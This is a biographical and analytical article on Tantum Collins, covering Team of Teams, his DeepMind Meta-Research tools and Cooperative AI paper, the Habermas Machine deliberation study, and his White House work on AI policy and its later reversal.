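# Tantum Collins: a professional biography, from Team of Teams to DeepMind and the White House

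## Who is Tantum Collins, and what did he help to argue in Team of Teams?

Tantum Collins, who goes by Teddy, is an American researcher and former White House official. He works on artificial intelligence and on how governments and other large organisations make decisions. He graduated from Yale in 2013 and spent the next year working with the retired general Stanley McChrystal on *Team of Teams*, a bestselling management book. He then took two master's degrees in Britain, spent about five years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and later held posts in two White House offices under President Biden. He now runs an AI research startup.

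Most public information about Tantum Collins's career comes from short biographies, each titled *Tantum Collins*, by organisations that employed, hosted or published him. These are Penguin Random House; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; and GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI. *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) is a three-hour interview with him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A Yale Daily News report (2013) covers his years at Yale.

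| When | Degree or post | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To 2013 | Yale University, BA in global affairs | CSET, Yale Daily News |
| 2013–14 | Work on *Team of Teams* | Yale Daily News |
| From 2014 | University of Cambridge, MPhil in international relations and politics, as a Marshall Scholar | CSET |
| Undated | London School of Economics (LSE), MSc in philosophy of science | CSET |
| About five years, before the White House | DeepMind, finally as research lead of its Meta-Research team | Penguin Random House, Wiblin and Harris |
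| Undated | CSET, nonresident fellow | Wiblin and Harris |
| 2021–22 | Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), assistant director | Wiblin and Harris |
| From about late 2023 | National Security Council (NSC), Director for Technology and National Security | Penguin Random House; date inferred from Wiblin and Harris |
| Current | Chief executive of an AI research startup | Penguin Random House |

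The biographies disagree on two points. CSET and Wiblin and Harris both date the book to 2014, but Penguin Random House published it on 12 May 2015. The error probably arose because the manuscript was nearly complete by the early summer of 2014. GovAI and Wiblin, who read the title out to him in 2023, give his OSTP position as Assistant Director for Technology Strategy, while Penguin Random House has "Technology Policy". "Strategy" is probably right, because the two sources closest in time to the job use it.

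The table omits a Harvard fellowship that some readers will expect to see. GovAI announced that Collins would spend 2023–24 as a fellow at Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center. In the 2023 interview, he told Wiblin that he had "tentatively accepted" an academic fellowship for the coming year but was instead going back to the White House within weeks. The announcement is still online, so readers could easily think he held the post.

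### A year with a general

At Yale, Collins was president of the Yale International Relations Association. He had studied, worked or done research in Jordan, China, India and Qatar, and was interested in the design of supranational institutions, according to the Marshall Scholarship's profile, *Tantum Collins*. He then went to Cambridge, although that profile and the Yale reports of the award all listed Oxford as his destination.

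From 2003, McChrystal led Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the US military command for elite counter-terrorism units, and he later commanded all coalition forces in Afghanistan. He lost that job in 2010, after *Rolling Stone* quoted one of his aides disparaging the vice president. That year he began teaching a graduate leadership seminar at Yale, which Collins took as an undergraduate. In the introduction to *Team of Teams* (2015), which he wrote with Collins and other colleagues, McChrystal says Collins made an "incredible impression" on him. He and his colleagues therefore asked Collins to spend his first year after graduation "leading this effort to capture the conclusions of our experiences and study".

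That phrase is the best evidence of what Collins contributed, and "leading" is a strong word for a general to use about a 2013 graduate. The timing supports it, since the manuscript came together during the year he gave to the project. The other two authors, David Silverman and Chris Fussell, were former Navy SEALs with a consultancy to build. But the title page reads "General Stanley McChrystal… with Tantum Collins, David Silverman and Chris Fussell", the "I" of the text is always McChrystal, and his consultancy, McChrystal Group, holds the copyright. *Team of Teams*, a Cranfield University blog post about the book, describes Collins as a writer and researcher for McChrystal. Norton (2018), reviewing the book for the *Naval War College Review*, thought that parts of it might be so interwoven that nobody could assign individual credit.

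Collins was the only one of the four co-authors without wartime experience, so the book's firsthand accounts of Iraq are not his. No source supports crediting General McChrystal with the war material and Collins with the history.

### From Taylor to a team of teams

The argument in Team of Teams starts with factory management. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor taught managers to study each task, find the "one best way" of doing it and have every worker follow it. McChrystal and his co-authors grant that this worked. They call Taylor's system excellent for "highly efficient execution of known, repeatable processes at scale", in a passage quoted in Admired Leadership's (2022) summary of the book. Their case depends mainly on that system being suited to processes that are "known" and "repeatable".

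Next they distinguish complicated problems from complex ones. A car engine is complicated. It has many parts, but they connect in fixed ways, so an expert can predict what happens when one moves. Planning suits problems of this kind. In a complex system, the parts act on one another so fast and in so many combinations that a small event can have large effects nobody foresaw. The authors claim that faster communication and tighter interdependence have made much of ordinary organisational life complex, and that big data will not make it predictable again. They conclude that managers should put adaptability before efficiency.

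Team of Teams takes Iraq in 2004 as its main case. The first chapter opens with a close-knit team of suicide bombers from al-Qaeda in Iraq preparing an operation in Baghdad and improvising around blocked streets. Readers naturally take them for Americans at first. The bombers are on their way to the opening of a sewage plant, where they kill thirty-five children. JSOC's task force had far better training, equipment and intelligence, but failed to stop them. The book attributes this to an environment that happened to suit a loose network, not to enemy genius. It describes al-Qaeda in Iraq as "more often than not" poorly trained and short of resources, and as the "lucky beneficiary" of that environment.

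The task force's small teams were superb, but cooperation broke down between them, in gaps that Walter Isaacson's foreword calls "blinks". Raiders, analysts and the intelligence agencies each guarded their own information, and in Iraq intelligence went stale quickly. Team of Teams uses the prisoner's dilemma from game theory to explain why good people behave this way. Each agency does best for itself by taking what others know and withholding what it knows, but when all of them do so, they all end up worse off.

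The first part of their two-part remedy is "shared consciousness", their name for extremely transparent information sharing, so that every team sees the whole situation and not only its own part. McChrystal ran a daily video conference on operations and intelligence across the force and its partner agencies, and he had units exchange people. Boyless, in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of *Team of Teams*, singles out the decision to put "top-notch" people into liaison posts away from the combat zone.

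Liaisons can connect a force that is too large for everyone to know everyone else. To use illustrative numbers that aren't from the book, a force of 1,000 people contains 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 possible pairs, more relationships than any organisation can build. Dividing the same people into 50 teams of 20 gives only 50 × 49 ÷ 2 = 1,225 pairs of teams. If one trusted contact links each pair, a team needs 49 outside contacts, so each member has to know 19 teammates and two or three outsiders well, instead of 999 people. This assumes that people who trust one member of a unit will trust the whole unit, which is a good reason to send your best officer as liaison rather than one you can spare.

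The other half is "empowered execution", which means letting the people closest to a problem decide without asking their superiors. McChrystal describes being awake in Iraq, deciding on the spot who would live and who would not. A chain of command that routes such choices through one man is slow, and he came to prefer what he calls "Eyes On—Hands Off", in which the commander watches everything and interferes little. The leader's work becomes more like a gardener's than a chess master's. Sharing information has to come first, because a team that decides alone without seeing the whole picture will make confident mistakes.

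### Eighteen raids and three hundred

McChrystal's favourite evidence is that the task force went from 18 raids in all of Iraq in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006. McChrystal Group (2014) put the 2004 figure on its slides for business audiences, and Shultz (2018) repeats both figures in *The Irreducible Minimum*, a study of the task force for the military journal *PRISM*. Deloitte's case study, *Joint Special Operations Task Force*, gives a slightly different baseline of 10 to 18 raids a month in 2003. It adds that staff and funding grew only minimally and that the force found a higher share of its targets. If that is right, the 17-fold rise did not come simply from more staff and money.

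This is impressive evidence about the organisation. Its speed partly reflected how quickly it learned. The blog Isegoria reproduces McChrystal's account of a single night in which the task force captured someone, then used what it found in the raid to go after a second person and then a third, neither of whom anybody had known about at dusk. But raids show what the task force did, not whether it was winning, and the record of violence complicates the simple story that it was.

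According to Shultz, violent incidents across Iraq exceeded 1,400 a week by September 2006, just after the task force reached 300 raids a month. They rose to nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007, then fell to under 200 by the end of 2009. McChrystal told Shultz that his raiding commanders had felt al-Qaeda in Iraq "cracking" as early as the end of 2006, though he admitted that this was counter-intuitive with violence still rising. They may have been right, since a network can weaken internally before its attacks drop. But this evidence comes from the people who ran the raids, and McChrystal also conceded that there was no "finite target set" against which to measure the network's losses. The number of raids is also an inconsistent measure of success. More raids were a sign of progress in 2006, but by 2009 so was a drop to two or three a night, because fewer targets remained.

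In 2007 the United States also sent about 30,000 extra troops, known as the surge, and adopted a strategy of clearing towns and then staying in them. In a movement called the Awakening, Sunni tribesmen turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq and joined the American side. In Anbar Province, where marines had begun working with the tribes in 2006, attacks fell from 450 a week in early January 2007 to fewer than 100 by July. Shultz counts the task force as one of four causes, and he quotes other researchers who concluded that without the Awakening, violence would still have been at mid-2006 levels when the surge ended.

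By contrast, Lamb and Munsing (2011) argue in *Secret Weapon* that the usual explanations miss an organisational innovation, teams drawn from several agencies, which put the insurgents' clandestine networks on the defensive. That is close to the thesis of *Team of Teams*, and it comes from outside McChrystal's firm. But they also argue that the teams gave measures to protect the population "a chance to take effect", so in their account the raids complemented the surge rather than being an alternative explanation. The fairest reading is that the reorganisation made the task force much faster and that this speed was one of several causes of the later calm, though nobody has shown how much it contributed.

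The raid count also does not measure harm to civilians or separate raids on the right house from raids on the wrong one. A force that multiplies its night raids by 17 will enter more wrong houses unless its error rate falls by the same factor. Deloitte's point about targets found suggests that accuracy improved, but it includes no figures for civilians killed, injured or wrongly detained. Shultz measures attacks, American deaths and enemy commanders removed. Norton lists legality among the questions the book does not address.

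In the early summer of 2014, when the book was almost finished, the Islamic State (ISIS), which had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul. In the introduction, McChrystal and his co-authors ask whether their success had been "a cruel illusion" and answer that it was real. They write that no fix is permanent, and that an organisation rolls back downhill when its leaders stop pushing it up.

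This defence is too convenient, because it credits the model when the enemy shrinks and blames a lack of upkeep when the enemy returns. It also fits the case badly, since the task force had left Iraq by the end of 2011 and the army that collapsed at Mosul was Iraq's. Shultz's political explanation is better. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki filled the officer corps with loyalists, and fewer than 10,000 of the more than 90,000 Awakening fighters received the government jobs planned for them. McChrystal gave Shultz a sounder account than the book does, saying that al-Qaeda in Iraq could re-emerge as long as the political causes of the conflict went unaddressed.

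### What reviewers made of it

The most common complaint about *Team of Teams* is that its ideas are old. Spinuzzi (2015), reviewing it on his blog, traced them to sources the book cites: John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt on networks, the military theorist John Boyd and the management scholar Henry Mintzberg. He thought a reader who knew those authors would learn little, though he recommended the book as a gentle introduction and found it far more readable than Boyd. David Segal, reviewing the audiobook for *The New York Times*, was harsher. He wrote that everybody had known since September 11 that the intelligence agencies did not talk to each other, and asked how this could be the big discovery of a war fought years later. The authors themselves do not claim that the concepts are original, and they say that the book "isn't a scientific study".

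Both reviewers also called the book a calling card for McChrystal's consultancy, with good reason. The authors describe their work with corporate clients, through the firm CrossLead, as one of the book's two lines of research. They were therefore selling the lessons of Iraq while judging that those lessons apply to almost every organisation. According to Boyless, all four authors, including Collins, were members of CrossLead when the book came out.

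Norton doubted that the model works everywhere. McChrystal could count on a degree of commitment that few employers see, and Norton could think of only a couple of comparable cases, such as NASA for a time. He wanted to know how a networked organisation recruits, promotes and keeps people who may leave in two years, and how its leaders cope with failure. He also noted the book's admission that sharing secrets with thousands of people invites leaks on the scale of Chelsea Manning's or Edward Snowden's. McChrystal holds that the benefits are worth the risk, a position Norton called bold and debatable.

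McChrystal went on to command a second war, which would have tested the book's argument better than any company could. Greentree (2015), in *Organizational Friction and the Team of Teams Approach in Afghanistan*, backed the scholar Kori Schake's criticism that the book should have compared his experiences of command. The Daily Signal's *Stanley McChrystal's Accidental Exposé About the Military* made a related point about his break with President Obama, a collapse of trust at the top that the book passes over. These omissions weaken the book more than its borrowed ideas do, because it draws a theory of organisation from one success, told by the man who led it, without considering the harder case.

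Boyless, an industrial engineer, liked the book and objected only to its treatment of Taylor. He quoted Taylor's 1912 testimony to Congress about a "mental revolution" that would let workers and managers share the gains of better methods, and he blamed Taylor's followers for the narrower doctrine. Collins still seemed critical of Taylorism in 2023. When Wiblin asked him how software that assigns staff to projects might go badly wrong, he first named "the dehumanisation of Taylorism".

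## What research has he done on AI, at DeepMind and afterwards?

Collins told Wiblin that he arrived at DeepMind with "almost no knowledge of anything about AI". He stayed for five and a half years and held several jobs, including, according to CSET, Principal for Research and Strategy. By the end he was a research scientist leading Meta-Research, a team that used machine learning to study research itself and to help managers decide what to work on.

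He saw this as continuing an interest in organisations that went back to *Team of Teams*. People in a group of a few dozen know roughly who is doing what, but in a laboratory of more than 1,000 they don't, so they sit through irrelevant meetings and miss news they would have wanted. Collins thought many of these were matching problems that ordinary recommendation software, of the kind Spotify and dating apps use, could already handle.

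For part of its work, the team used publication data to track which branches of machine learning were growing, which places were producing talented graduates, which conferences suited DeepMind's interests, and how rival laboratories and countries compared. The rest of its work was about DeepMind's own staff.

### Papers, lunches and forecasts

The tool with the best reviews recommended papers. Adam Liska, a member of the team, built it because researchers post far more AI papers every week than anyone can read. It used the up-to-date records of people's work in DeepMind's internal project management system. It turned each person's or project's record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text as a point in space, with texts on similar subjects close together. It then did the same for new papers from the preprint server arXiv and recommended the nearest ones.

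In an invented example with only two dimensions, games and language, a researcher's project sits at (0.8, 0.6) and three new papers sit at (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A common measure of closeness multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, so that identical points score 1. The first paper scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, the paper purely about games 0.80, and the paper purely about language 0.60, so the researcher gets the first paper. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and their axes rarely have such clear meanings.

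The team also recommended conference workshops and ran a lunch tool that paired colleagues who had never worked together but had similar enough interests to learn from each other. Collins warned that the closest match is not always the best one. For example, a paper that scored a perfect 1 might be one the researcher had written. He wanted matches that were similar enough for the researcher to follow but different enough to be surprising.

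Collins also worked on an internal forecasting competition with a certified superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events. He told Wiblin that he had learned a lot from this colleague, but he gave no results from the competition.

Collins acknowledged that he could prove little about how well these tools worked. People said they liked the paper recommender, and they clicked on a high share of its suggestions. But DeepMind had too few staff for the kind of randomised trial that a company with millions of users can run, so he could not measure any gain in efficiency. The lunch tool was even harder to judge. The team took it down when COVID arrived, and he admitted that people may have enjoyed it just because they like having lunch together.

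The click rate measures how often a paper's title looked relevant, not whether reading the paper led to better research. Collins said that recommenders which only maximise clicks can drag people down unproductive rabbit holes. His colleagues found the tool useful, but nobody has shown that it changed what DeepMind discovered.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Collins applied it to management in general. A firm can easily count the lines of code someone writes or the trips a driver makes, but it is much harder to measure whether that person will still be happy in the job after 18 months. Software that optimises for what is easy to count can therefore make work worse while appearing to improve it.

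Collins cited gig work as a warning. Ten or fifteen years earlier, he said, somebody could have described it just as optimistically, as work with flexible hours, no slow bureaucracy and no middle managers handing out tasks. It did bring some flexibility, but it also harmed many of the people doing the work. Better measurement alone would not fix this, because a firm that can easily replace unhappy staff may have no reason to care whether they are happy. Even so, Collins said he would be "shocked" if the most successful organisations of 2035 looked anything like today's.

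### Open Problems in Cooperative AI

Collins's best-known paper from his DeepMind years is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). *Open Problems* discusses cooperation between agents, human or machine, and proposes a new field of research. Collins is the fourth of its eight authors. Allan Dafoe was then at GovAI in Oxford, and the other seven were at DeepMind.

They complained that AI's best-known successes had come in chess, Go and two-player poker, games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Such games are easy to analyse, but they give the players no reason to cooperate. To check that the bias was real, they counted citations. When machine learning papers cited multi-agent work, around 10–15% of those citations were to work on pure conflict, compared with only 2% in economics papers. Most situations mix shared and opposed interests, so they thought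 the field was working on the wrong problems.

They defined Cooperative AI as research aimed at helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This differs from AI alignment, which aims to make a machine pursue its owner's goals. Two perfectly aligned assistants could still fail to reach a good deal for their owners, just as two loyal lawyers can fail their clients.

The paper organises the field around the capabilities of understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It illustrates them with simple games, including the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can catch a hare alone. In the paper's numbers, a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare is worth 0, and hunting a stag alone is worth −1.2. If a hunter thinks the other will go for the stag with probability *p*, joining in is worth *p* − 1.2(1 −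 *p*), which is above zero only when *p* is more than about 55%. So two hunters who each think the other is 50% likely to go for the stag will both hunt hares, although both would rather share a stag.

Communication lets the two hunters coordinate on the stag. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, neither has any reason to do something else. Understanding each other's wishes isn't enough, because both already know that the stag is better.

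Talk achieves much less in the prisoner's dilemma, the game that *Team of Teams* used to explain why intelligence agencies hoard information. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5. A player gets 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so a bare promise to cooperate is worthless. A commitment solves the problem if one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, because the other then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting.

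Institutions make such commitments possible. Examples include a court that enforces contracts and an arrangement that makes the same parties meet again. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *q*, and a player who is cheated never cooperates again. Cheating gains a player 0.5 now but loses 1 in each later round, and there will be *q*/(1 − *q*) later rounds on average. Cooperating is therefore better when *q* is above one third. The liaison officers whom McChrystal's units exchanged were an institution in this sense, because they gave each unit a continuing relationship to lose.

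Dafoe and colleagues admitted that the same skills can do harm. Companies can cooperate to fix prices, and an agent that can make a credible promise can also make a credible threat. But they proposed that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued, among other things, that improvements in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, and cited nuclear weapons, whose owners have deterred one another. This is the weakest part of the paper, because it depends on the gains being widely shared, which nobody can guarantee. The nuclear example is also only one case, and it includes the Cuban missile crisis, which they call a "near catastrophe".

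The case for calling Collins a multi-agent researcher rests mainly on this one paper, which is a survey and research agenda and reports no experiments in which agents learn to cooperate. It doesn't list who wrote which parts, and two passages that resemble his other work only hint at his contribution. One is the citation count, which is the kind of analysis that Meta-Research did. The other is the question of whether people would accept a voting system that worked better but that they could not understand, a question he raised again in 2023.

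Researchers still use the agenda. Four of its eight authors, not including Collins, made the case again in *Nature* in 2021 with two new colleagues. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published a technical report on the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting. Three of Collins's former co-authors, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson, co-wrote it. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) cites all three works. This is good evidence that researchers find the framework useful, though citations don't show how many of the open problems anyone has solved.

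### The Habermas Machine

The other well-known paper Collins co-authored applies AI to cooperation between people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that helps small groups agree on a statement about a political question. The researchers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will agree.

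The system works like a mediator who sees each party privately. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. This process runs several times to produce several statements, which the group then rates and ranks. Everyone writes a private critique of the group's favourite, and the system uses the critiques to produce revised statements for the group to rank.

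The choice of voting rule matters because a language model tends to produce near-duplicates. In a group of five, three people might each favour a different one of three almost identical drafts, while the other two favour a very different fourth draft. Counting first choices would elect the fourth draft with two votes, even though the other three people like it least. The researchers used the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. The fourth draft would then lose 3–2 to each of the others, so the similar drafts can't split the vote.

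In total, 5,734 people in the UK took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

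This is a real but modest win over amateurs, and it doesn't show that the machine beats a professional mediator. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also gave the machine's statements higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The judges found the statements clearer, more informative and less coloured by the writer's own opinion, but they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

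In three further sets of groups, people preferred the statement revised using the critiques to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. To check that people weren't just favouring the later statement, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques, and groups ranked those lower.

People's own positions also changed. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split 4–1 scores 60 points and a group split 3–2 scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, equivalent to one person in a 3–2 group joining the majority in roughly one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that ended up unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator, agreement did not change.

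Mediation in general, rather than the AI in particular, may have brought people together. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The AI is faster and cheaper, writing in seconds what took people several minutes. The researchers think it could serve groups of hundreds, but they tested it only on groups of up to five.

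They also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who met for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. To check whether the machine was steering people, the researchers looked for a link between slanted statements and changes of mind, and found no significant one. But the estimate was in the direction that steering would produce, and it came from a fairly small sample, so it can't rule out some steering.

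The assembly also left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies normally include. The researchers acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed consensus, and they recommend using it only as one part of a larger process.

Others have objected to the idea more than to the statistics. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepted the findings as sound but argued that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. That's a fair point about a system whose users never speak to one another. Tessler and colleagues had conceded that private mediation may lose non-verbal cues and the chance to get to know people. They answer a related worry, that agreement may not be a good goal, by saying that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement without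 giving up their own view. That works as a defence of the statements, but the study also counted convergence in people's positions as a success, and majorities gained support more often than minorities did.

Later work has not settled much of this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that, despite the speculation and demonstrations, relatively little empirical work has examined whether such tools are effective. The underlying model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022, so the 56% figure is a poor guide to what a current model could do. The researchers released their data and code, so it would be fairly easy to repeat the experiment with newer models.

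Collins is the ninth of twelve authors. The paper's list of contributions credits him with methodology, but not with the original idea, running the experiments or writing, so he helped to design the study. The team gathered its data between January and August 2023, a period that fell mostly between his two White House jobs. He told Wiblin at the time that he was still working with former DeepMind colleagues on using language models for large-scale deliberation, which was most likely this project.

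### Privacy tools and CSET

GovAI lists one publication by Collins, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, which he wrote with Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and Andrew Trask. Privacy-enhancing technologies let people learn from data without seeing it. For instance, hospitals could train a shared model to find tumours in mammograms without giving any patient's scans to a company. The paper proposes that similar tools could help govern AI.

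Suppose three laboratories want to tell a regulator how much computing power they used in total, but none will reveal its own figure. Their figures are 5, 7 and 9. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. The first laboratory might split 5 into 2, 4 and −1. Each laboratory then adds the three parts it holds and publishes the result. The three results sum to 21, the true total, and nobody has learned anyone else's figure.

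Collins told Wiblin that these methods could be used to check what models can do, or how large a training run was, without collecting "creepy surveillance data". He acknowledged that they have usually needed a lot of extra computing. They also keep the inputs secret without guaranteeing that they are honest. If a laboratory enters 3 instead of 5, the total will be wrong and the calculation won't reveal the error, so a regulator would still need some way to verify the inputs.

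His fellowship at CSET is the least documented part of his research. CSET calls him a Research Fellow, while Wiblin and Harris call him a nonresident one, which suggests a part-time role. He worked there on China's AI capabilities, intentions and laws, as he also did at DeepMind and in government. He is proficient in Mandarin. The CSET research he praised most was similar to Meta-Research's work. It combined messy records of papers and patents to see who works with whom and on what. CSET's biography of him doesn't list any papers he wrote there.

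## What did he do in the White House, and where did he go next?

Collins worked for two White House bodies that deal with AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology, and the National Security Council (NSC) coordinates foreign and security policy. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Collins described OSTP as the more conceptual of the two. Its staff draw up long-range plans, such as how the government should fund cures for a disease. NSC staff work closer to senior leaders' decisions, which he thought gave them more immediate influence but left them reacting to events.

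Dean Ball, who spent a few months at OSTP in 2025 under President Trump, was blunter about the difference. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview about his time there, he said OSTP has no formal power, controls no budget and usually ends up as the NSC's "little brother". He also said the NSC in practice "runs the country" in the Biden administration. That exaggerates, but both men put the NSC closer to power, so Collins's second job was probably more influential.

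### At OSTP, 2021–22

Collins worked on OSTP's national security team and, according to GovAI, oversaw a portfolio of AI and national security issues. He has given few details about this work. He told Wiblin that he coordinated a fair amount with the European Union on AI while it was still drafting its AI Act, though he did not claim to be an expert on the act's several thousand proposed amendments.

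He also worked on high-skilled immigration, about which he had known "basically nothing" before he arrived. He came away astonished that the United States makes so little use of the fact that huge numbers of people want to move there. He argued that poorer countries often gain too, despite worries about losing talent, because emigrants send back money and knowledge and keep working with people at home. He accepted one objection from people worried about AI, that more talent could speed up the development of more capable systems.

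OSTP's best-known AI document from those years is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of protections that people should be able to expect from automated systems. Collins worked on AI in the same office when it came out in October 2022, but he told Wiblin that the science and society team produced it. He spoke of the document with admiration, so he had no reason to play down a role in it.

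### At the NSC, 2023–25

According to Penguin Random House, Collins returned to the White House as Director for Technology and National Security and handled AI issues at the NSC. The title is less senior than it sounds, since Ball described the number of NSC directors and senior directors as quite large. Collins probably started by autumn 2023, since his interview with Wiblin took place shortly before his return, and in it they discussed a July 2023 OpenAI announcement as a few days old.

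President Biden signed three main AI measures in this period. The first, an executive order in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. It did this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry. The order also called for a national security memorandum on AI. Trump rescinded the order within days of taking office in January 2025.

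The resulting memorandum, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is usually called NSM-25. Earlier White House guidance on AI covered only systems outside national security, according to MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI*. NSM-25 set out how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI safely, and it made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It focused on frontier models, which it defined as general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

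On 5 June 2026, less than two years after Biden issued NSM-25, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) to replace it. The White House complained that Biden's memorandum had "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026).

Biden signed the third measure, an order on AI infrastructure, in his last week in office. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for very large AI data centres, and it required those companies to match the centres' electricity use with new clean power. Trump revoked it in July 2025 as part of an order to speed up permits for data centres, so none of the three measures is still in force.

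Unlike them, the AI Safety Institute still exists, in a reduced form. Now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. It still tests models and has voluntary agreements with the leading developers. But an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 gives the most important decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that the order gives NIST only a consulting role, and that NSPM-11 doesn't mention the Commerce Department.

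OpenAI and others in the industry have lobbied for CAISI to keep its testing role. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Benedict Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and that no one gave a reason.

Under Biden, developers voluntarily submitted models to a civilian body for testing, and officials pressed for shared international norms. NSPM-11 has the national security agencies do the testing themselves and write their requirements into contracts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Contracts bind suppliers, unlike voluntary agreements, but they cover only what the government buys, so they do little about a dangerous model that a company sells to other customers.

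### What was his part in these measures?

The public account of Collins's role is his own. In a profile reproduced in *Inherent* (2026), a listing in Founderlodge's database of startup funding, he writes that he co-authored NSM-25 and helped establish the AI Safety Institute. He doesn't mention the infrastructure order or the October 2023 order, and any part he had in either is not public.

His claim about NSM-25 is plausible, because an NSC director for technology would be expected to work on a national security memorandum on AI. But "co-authoring" can mean different things in the White House. Ball, who drafted most of Trump's AI Action Plan, explained that every agency sends comments on a draft and that many of the comments conflict. Whoever "holds the pen" decides between them, and so has real power over the result. Other contributors may write a section that someone else then rewrites.

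Collins says he co-authored NSM-25, but he doesn't say whether he drafted the text himself. Presidential memoranda carry the president's name, not those of the staff who wrote them, and nobody outside government can say which parts are his. "Helping to establish" the AI Safety Institute is an even vaguer claim, since many people in several agencies could truthfully make it.

### How he described government

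In his 2023 interview, Collins said more about how the government handled AI than about what he did there. He agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that no single official had to think about the consequences of AI as a whole. AI was new to most of government and too general to fit the categories around which departments had developed. Government had also done little to drive the previous decade of progress in machine learning.

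Responsibility was therefore spread across many bodies. Besides the NSC's technology team, Collins listed three groups inside OSTP, as well as NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. He admitted he had thought the Department of Energy did "wind farms and things" until he discovered that it runs the national laboratories and much of the country's nuclear work. He hadn't done all his schooling in the United States, and he learned some basic civics on the job.

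Wiblin then asked who could step in if a laboratory's model suddenly turned out to be dangerous. Collins had not worked on this, but he thought it would depend on the type of incident. A cyberattack would fall to one set of officials, while physical harm might involve anyone from the local fire department to the FBI or the National Guard. He had read an analysis concluding that the Defense Production Act probably couldn't force AI companies to do or stop particular research. He expected somebody to find a usable power after a fair amount of confusion about which one.

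This was a good forecast. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, the Treasury secretary was one of the most active officials because banks were exposed. Six months earlier, the Treasury had done very little on AI. Then, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. It had previously applied these controls to AI mainly through chips and chipmaking equipment. They were built for a different purpose, and Horizon notes that neither of that month's presidential documents had mentioned them. Horizon also expects that a scare about AI and biology would bring in another set of agencies.

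The NSC has lost influence since Collins left. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who also runs the NSC, reorganised it in May 2025, and many of its technology policy processes passed to OSTP by default. Ball said this made OSTP stronger inside the White House but perhaps weaker in disputes with the departments, because it no longer had the NSC's backing. He also argued that Trump's OSTP, with 25 or 30 people, achieved considerably more than Biden's, which he had heard had about 150, partly because large teams fight over territory. He was comparing his own office with a rival administration's, which is a reason to discount the claim somewhat. But he and Collins described the same problem, that AI is part of every office's work and no single office is responsible for it.

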